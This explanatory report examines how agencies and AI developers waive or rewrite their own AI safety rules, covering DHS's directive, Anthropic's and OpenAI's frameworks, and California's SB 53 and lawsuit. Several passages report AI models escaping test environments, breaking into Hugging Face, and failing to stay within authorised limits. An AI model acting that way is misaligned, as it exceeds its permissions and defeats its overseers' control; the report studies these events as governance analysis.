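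Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that the file "gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides that a system is less risky. OMB is partly to blame, because its reporting guidance requires the safeguard fields only for fully deployed systems that an agency has determined to be high-impact, so an agency can omit them once it changes the label. OMB's list of inventory fields also has no field for explaining a downgrade, even though M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

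Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the pilot exemption for a system that was already running. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO has certified it. The agency should still let affected people opt out where possible and follow the practices where practicable. The exemption is reasonable in itself, because an agency often has to try a system to learn how well it works.

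ICE's licence plate reader had been operational since September 2025, according to DHS. In July 2026 ICE relabelled it a pilot without explaining why and deleted the entries on its safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE may have scaled the system back. If it didn't, a tool with unfinished safeguards became exempt from the safety requirements about ten months after it went into use. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot that could be used to check whether the system qualifies as one.

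Other entries had been wrong about whether a system was in use. Until July, the inventory listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The corrected entry gave a start date of June 2025. Bowman nevertheless praised the corrected entry, which named the vendor and explained the risks and how ICE reduces them.

The update also contained changes in the other direction. DHS raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. DHS did not say whether OMB's rules contributed to that decision.

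Outside checks of the inventory have reached different conclusions. In a 2024 report, GAO found that DHS did not verify its entries and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed wasn't AI. In February 2026, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards for openness. These two 2026 judgements are partly compatible, because an agency can fill in every required field and still leave readers unable to tell whether a system is safe.

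### Waiving DHS's own prohibitions

OMB's waivers cover only the practices that OMB requires. DHS has its own rules in Directive 139-08, including the prohibitions that its CAIO has been able to waive since September 2026. The January 2025 version had no waiver clause. The new clause also covers the policies that implement the directive. MeriTalk reported that the CAIO must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the "technical and operational reasons" for the exception.

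Law, regulation and government-wide policy place outside limits on the clause, but how much they protect people varies by prohibition. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the prohibitions as they stood in January 2025, and the revision mostly matches that list.

| DHS prohibits | What would still restrict it after a waiver |
| --- | --- |
| Relying on AI alone for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denial of benefits | OMB's human-oversight practice, unless the CAIO waives that as well, and constitutional limits on arrests and searches |
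| Unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance or tracking | Surveillance law, but M-25-21 contains no ban on surveillance that is lawful and improper |
| Decisions based on unlawful or improper use of traits such as race or religion, or of predicted behaviour | Discrimination law, which may not cover predictions of behaviour |
| Sharing data with third parties who will use it in ways that break the law or government policy | The same laws and policies, but not DHS's own policies |

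The clause matters most for uses that are legal but that DHS had chosen to prohibit. M-25-21 mostly sets rules for how agencies use risky AI and bans few uses, so waiving a DHS prohibition doesn't necessarily conflict with it. Under M-25-21, DHS could run a large surveillance system, but the system would probably count as high-impact, and DHS would then have to test and monitor it.

OMB's M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies, but DHS's directive covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems. For those uses, the CAIO can waive DHS's rules without meeting any of OMB's conditions for a waiver, although other laws and national security policies still apply.

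DHS's clause also requires less of the CAIO than OMB's does, with no annual certification, report to OMB or public summary. Technical and operational reasons are an odd basis for waiving a ban meant to protect people's rights, because there will be many such reasons to use a surveillance system that works well.

Most safety requirements allow exceptions, and some would be dangerous without them, so Bowman went too far when he told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." His specific objections are stronger. The privacy and civil rights offices don't have to review a waiver independently, and a waiver has no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the requirement of consistency with other policies would restrain anyone, because a competent CAIO could write a justification that explained away any conflict.

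DHS also weakened the position of one official who might object, the chief privacy officer. The officer used to have to ensure that AI did not "erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that AI complies with them.

One argument for the clause is that M-25-21 did not require DHS to write these prohibitions, and a department that can never make exceptions may write narrower bans, or none. DHS could also have changed the prohibitions. A waiver for one use, with written reasons, would leave the ban in force for everything else, and DHS could reverse the waiver without another revision. But these arguments hold only if the waivers are narrow and somebody outside the CAIO's office can see them. DHS could answer most of the criticism by applying OMB's waiver conditions to its own clause.

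DHS has not publicly made that case or any other. The closest it has come to a position is a statement ICE gave Wilkinson about a $125 million contract, awarded in September to Thomson Reuters Special Services, for services that could be used to monitor a million people and flag potential crime and fraud before it happens. ICE said it would check any use of AI under the contract for consistency with the directive. This confirms that the directive applies, but leaves open whether the CAIO would waive the surveillance prohibition if the contract violated it.

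No waiver under the new clause has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because DHS does not have to announce one.

### Military AI

M-25-21 leaves military AI largely to other policies. The main policy for autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

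This is a self-granted waiver, since the department wrote the directive and its second-highest official decides on exceptions. But its purpose is narrower than the DHS clause's, and a more senior official signs it. Urgency can justify skipping a slow review in wartime, but it is a poor reason to keep skipping the review once there is time to hold it. At that point, the weapon's makers and users can tell reviewers the most about how it behaves.

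The department's AI strategy of January 2026 reportedly went further and gave a board the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. If the power is as broad as that sounds, it could cover Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not statute. If the board was set up to remove obstacles to AI, it would have the same conflict of interest as a CAIO who promotes AI and grants waivers, and its waivers could apply to weapons.

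Outsiders would have little chance of counting these waivers. OMB's reporting rules don't cover national security systems, so the department need not report a waiver for an autonomous weapon to OMB or publish a summary. It must do both for its other AI, such as software for benefits or hiring, like any other agency. But OMB exempts the department from the public inventory, so outsiders cannot see how many high-impact systems it has, or how many it has decided are not high-impact.

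## How AI developers depart from their own safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards a model needs, depending on its capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Frameworks are basically conditional promises. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises to filter dangerous requests and protect the model from theft.

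### Every role in one company

The company that writes a safety framework also trains and sells the models, and it decides whether to excuse itself from the framework's requirements. DHS likewise decides whether to excuse itself from its own AI directive. But an AI developer also runs most of the tests that determine whether a requirement applies, so it can avoid a safeguard by finding that a model falls just short of the threshold, without granting itself an exception.

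Such findings can be close calls. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, in effect compensating for a requirement it had decided did not apply, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

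Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to publish safety documents, and the companies have written these separately from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) announced its document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. According to that document, OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore break its own policy without breaking the law, though critics have also alleged breaches of the California statute.

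### Exception and amendment clauses compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and Google DeepMind may have amended its own since September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
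| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may approve an exception | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk is acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | The chief executive or a person he designates, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision | Internal councils approve the plan for a model that nears a threshold |
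| Who may amend the text | The board, on a proposal from the same two officials and after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the internal safety group | The company, with no outside approver |
| What the company must publish | A Risk Report every three to six months, including noteworthy departures, and each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect | Findings under the framework, and any adjustment made because of a rival | No fixed schedule. The company aims to tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk |
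| Whether a rival's conduct can lower the requirement | Yes | Yes, on four conditions | Yes, because the company may not adopt some safeguards unless others do |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to approve certain Risk Reports and to select outside reviewers for them. But to change the safety policy itself, the board only has to consult the Trust and does not need its agreement.

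None of the three companies has a formal waiver procedure like the Department of Energy's, with a request, criteria and a docket of decisions. Anthropic comes closest. When it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to follow that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. Readers may therefore learn of an exception months after it began, and the company judges which exceptions are noteworthy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a model can go ahead and also rules on what the policy means, so the same official can decide that a doubtful case needs no exception.

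### Amending the pledge: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic in effect promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had put measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and one of safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommended safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

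| | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry |
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Hold the model back | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks |
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever it can't keep the risk acceptable | Only in certain circumstances, such as a clear lead over competitors |

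Anthropic could always revise its old policy, and it had warned that it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. But a reader would reasonably have taken the main text as a promise to stop.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so a measure that normally improved ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold. Even then, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges how close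 the race is, and in a close race the promise may never apply.

Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gave three main reasons. First, thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such trials could finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

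Ambiguous thresholds are a weak reason to drop a pledge to pause, because Anthropic says it had handled unclear cases by adopting the safeguards as a precaution and had found the burden reasonable. The impossibility of the strongest safeguards is a better reason to change something, but the old pledge was meant for that situation, since a promise not to build a dangerous model without adequate safeguards restrains a company most when those safeguards don't exist. Anthropic therefore also needed to argue that stopping alone would leave the world no safer. It did so, writing that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace.

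Anthropic also considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found a loosened definition much harder to notice than a dropped promise.

Anthropic has also documented the change well in public, keeping the old versions online, logging each amendment and giving reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Judged by the questions suggested earlier for spotting a disguised waiver, version 3.0 does well on reasons but badly on notice, because the company announced it on the day it took effect.

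A smaller amendment looks more suspicious because it relaxed a security standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the standard for Anthropic's third level of safeguards (ASL-3), which the company first activated that month. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment also excluded those by sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been.

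Critics objected mainly to the loss of the pledge. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3 in a list of actions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list, which describes the new policy as abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's separate legal-compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

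Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these choices had cost the company a good deal. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back when it doesn't have to, but unlike a pledge, they don't let outsiders know in advance what the company will do.

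### A built-in condition: OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote its exception into the rule. When OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
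- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. But the clause is fairly strict compared with the other self-granted waivers described so far. OpenAI would have to announce its adjustment and keep a minimum level of protection, whereas DHS's Chief AI Officer may waive a prohibition without telling the public or putting any protection in its place.

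But the minimum depends on the rival. If a careless developer releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The third condition should prevent that, but it shares a weakness with NASA's waivers, because several developers could each decide that their own adjustment adds little to the overall risk, and nobody would be responsible for the total. The clause also has no expiry date, so OpenAI wouldn't automatically have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

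OpenAI's statements suggest that it would struggle to meet the first condition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press, reports that in late 2026 the company complained that it had to make costly choices about safety without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that its rivals have fallen short if it doesn't know what standards they apply.

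OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. It may never need the clause, because it can amend the framework without meeting any of the four conditions. In the same 2025 update, it made a change unrelated to a rival's release when it stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, as Fortune noted.

### A skipped approval: GPT-4 in India

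In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such releases, and it had not approved the test.

The claim became public in June 2024, when The New York Times published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had tried out an early version of the model there without the joint board's approval.

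Microsoft's admission strongly supports the central claim, because the company had no reason to invent a lapse it had just denied. What OpenAI's leaders knew is less certain. In her 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey wrote that nobody told OpenAI's board, and that the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Her account deserves more caution because it depends on people involved in the later fight over Altman's dismissal.

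Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI did not publish its first safety framework until December 2023, so it is wrong to describe the episode, as people sometimes do, as OpenAI breaking its framework. The test was a limited trial, not a full launch, but it is a clear example of an operation going ahead without a required approval. There was no waiver with reasons or conditions that someone could later review, and the public learned of the missing approval only because a former employee spoke to a newspaper about 18 months later.

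Anthropic has disclosed some lapses of its own, all of them minor. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, it listed four:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to leave the required safety margin for a model trained with six times the computing power.

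Anthropic judged that none of these departures posed more than minimal risk, which seems right for a three-day delay. The incomplete tests are harder to dismiss, because they could make a model look less capable than it is. The company's remedies included making the policy more flexible and extending the testing interval from three months to six, which it argued would prevent rushed, low-quality tests. That is plausible, but a company that reviews its own compliance can always extend a deadline after missing it.

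### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI enforced some of its own requirements in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* explained that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

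Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), which is more than the company would have needed to spend just to look careful.

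It is less clear that the written framework caused the pause. The 2025 edition required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of new controls it had written itself. That may have satisfied the rule, since the company hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating and was free to specify the controls. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it to Astra.

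The pause also came after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitors as a result. The episode is evidence that OpenAI will hold back after an embarrassing breach, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its own tests raised a concern that nobody outside knew about.

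The second case is closer to that situation. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own test results. It is unclear from the press account whether the framework required this or managers simply judged the model unfit to sell. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure by then.

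It is also not publicly clear who made either decision. The framework gives the final say to Altman, the chief executive, or to someone he designates, so he presumably approved both. The role of the safety staff is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Knowing who recommended a pause, and who, if anyone, opposed it, would help outsiders judge whether the safety staff can stop a release or only advise against it.

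Anthropic also slowed down when no rule required it to. In November Amodei announced a six-week delay in the first stage of training for new frontier models. The delay runs until January, when Anthropic will review it and extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional people to safety work. Anthropic had amended its policy in April to clarify that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. No written rule limits when it can resume or requires it to record its reasons for doing so.

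### Does restraint only hand the lead to careless rivals?

Developers most often defend these exceptions by arguing that a careless company will overtake a careful one that stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

The argument can be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if a careful developer leads the field and 5% if a careless one does. A delay would let the careful developer finish a safeguard that halves its own figure to 0.5%. If the delay also raises the rival's chance of taking the lead from zero to *d*, the overall risk becomes

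(1 − *d*) × 0.5% + *d* × 5%.

This exceeds the original 1% once *d* is above about 11%, so a delay that gave the rival a 20% chance of taking over would do more harm than good. If the rival's risk were only 2%, twice the careful developer's, the delay would be worthwhile unless *d* exceeded a third.

The argument holds only if the delay would lose the company its lead and the rival is much worse. Neither is obvious for the delays that companies have made so far. OpenAI said that suspending the training and testing of its most capable models hurt it competitively, but that doesn't mean it lost the lead. Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 without waiting for the other to agree. That is some evidence that a company can pause for weeks without serious harm to its competitive position, though it doesn't show that one could do so for a year.

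The argument also assumes that a pause has no good effect on competitors. Amodei believes the opposite about safety practices in general. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", other companies copy a responsible practice because it helps attract staff and customers. He accepts that this works better for the leading company but says it also works to some extent for the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi emphasised that concession because it weakens the case for staying in front. If a company in second place can still lead others to adopt safer practices, falling behind does less harm.

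Amodei's point about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against a halt by every company in democratic countries than against one company keeping its own promise. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI took the lead, an American company would still be ahead. To use this argument against a unilateral pause, Anthropic would have to show that its absence would slow democratic countries as a whole, or that OpenAI would be much more dangerous in the lead.

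Every developer can make the same argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may each believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them is right. If all three relax their safeguards because of the others, the public faces more risk than if all three had kept them. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. OpenAI has proposed common standards so that a cautious company isn't penalised, as InfoCom reported, but left open how anyone would enforce them. Both approaches need a way to check what each company does.

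The argument from competition doesn't justify some departures, even if its assumptions hold. A company can't lose its lead by applying a safeguard that takes almost no time, so competition doesn't justify skipping one. Asking a joint board to review a small test in India would probably have taken almost no time. Competition is also a poor justification when no rival is close, which is why Anthropic retained its commitment to delay in that case.

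A race with careless rivals doesn't justify making exceptions in secret. A company might have to lower a safeguard to keep up, but it rarely has to hide that it did so. It can announce the exception while withholding technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor, much as Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its Risk Reports. Secrecy also makes the race worse, because competitors who suspect hidden exceptions have a reason to make their own, and legislators can't respond to a problem that companies conceal.

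Both companies' policies partly accept this. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes because of a rival. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and how that affected the decision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that this lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable even while it proceeds. Anthropic must also report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. These duties apply only when a company admits that it is relying on the argument, so a company can avoid them by quietly deciding that its model is below the threshold or by skipping an approval without telling anyone.

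## Outside checks on AI developers' departures

Until 2026, an AI developer in the United States usually had no legal duty to keep the promises in its own safety framework. That January, a California law, SB 53, began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed their own laws, and companies have also agreed to some voluntary checks. These checks work only if someone outside the company can learn of a departure, judge whether it was justified and get it reversed.

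### What California requires

SB 53 applies in full to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it lets the company decide what to say about each. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses them.

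Outsiders can learn of a departure through company disclosures and employee reports. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent of third parties' involvement. Employees who handle serious safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. Legislators amended the bill to remove contractors from this protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

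Companies must also assess the risks of models they use internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the public records law, so the public can't see the results.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a court then decides whether the company broke its framework. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. The law itself gives nobody the power to stop a release or restore a safeguard.

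### Lowering the standard legally

The law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can probably avoid a violation by changing the framework first. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum standard for the new version.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to get an outside review of every new model, but wants to release one on 1 March without a review. It could delete the promise on 28 February, release the model the next day and publish the new framework by 30 March. The company would have to disclose in the report accompanying the model how far outsiders were involved, so an alert reader might notice the missing review at once, but might not learn for weeks that the company had dropped the promise, or why. The attorney general could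 argue that a company remains bound by its published framework until it publishes a new one, since the law doesn't specify when a change takes effect.

SB 53 therefore makes it risky for a developer to waive a requirement secretly but does little to deter it from rewriting its framework. A framework can also contain its own exception clause. If the clause lets the chief executive approve departures, an approved departure complies with the framework and, on a plain reading, with the law.

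The publication rule is still worth having. The Department of Energy approved some of its rewritten reactor orders in August 2025 but didn't publish them until February 2026. A developer that took that long would violate SB 53. The law also requires the developer to give a reason, which can't be materially false or misleading unless the developer gave it reasonably and in good faith.

### The missing risk tiers

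In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal-compliance document from May.

That document commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

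OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found that the system cards, the safety documents that accompany the models, had no tiers and no sections matching the four risks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the other document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

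That answer doesn't explain the missing tiers. If OpenAI assigned them privately, it left them out of reports that must summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. If it never assigned them, it appears to have broken the framework. OpenAI could argue that its tests under the Preparedness Framework serve the same purpose, and this is plausible for cyberattacks. It publicly rated Astra "Critical", which probably gives readers more information than a tier number would. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

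The public evidence strongly supports the allegation, although only a court can decide whether OpenAI broke the law. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting every missing tier separately would raise it to $12 million.

The Midas Project had made an earlier complaint in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework. The group claimed that OpenAI then failed to follow the framework, and argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

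This is a reasonable standard for a company that writes its own rules, because otherwise it benefits from its own vague wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it would investigate.

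### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter, the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation.

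California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that these were the company's own reports, "not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks".

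The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A developer can therefore be sued over a safety promise even if the promise never appeared in its SB 53 framework. As reported, the case doesn't concern the missing risk tiers, and Bonta does not appear to have brought a separate case about them.

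Unlike SB 53, the older laws also let a court order a company to change its conduct. Bonta wants an order making OpenAI test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. Still, the order to change how OpenAI tests models probably matters more than the fines.

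In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also listed the company's responses, including independent reports and stronger safeguards. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. But the deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's own promises were true, and its competitors' failures don't affect that.

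Bonta filed four months after the attack, when no court had ruled on the allegations. A lawsuit can reverse a lasting practice but is too slow to stop a single release. OpenAI would also have known much sooner than the state whether its tests followed its policies.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and follows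 California's approach more closely.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. California legislators considered third-party audits before passing a narrower law, according to the law firm Steptoe. An auditor with access to internal records could find a skipped test that no employee had reported. But if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company that has lowered the standards in that framework will still pass.

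The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own frameworks require. Under Articles 91 to 93, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a developer offers specific safety measures during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding, and the developer then can't excuse itself from it.

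The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will apply them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must log how and why they change their safety frameworks, and send the European Commission each update within five business days of confirming it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers still set their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to defend those choices to a regulator.

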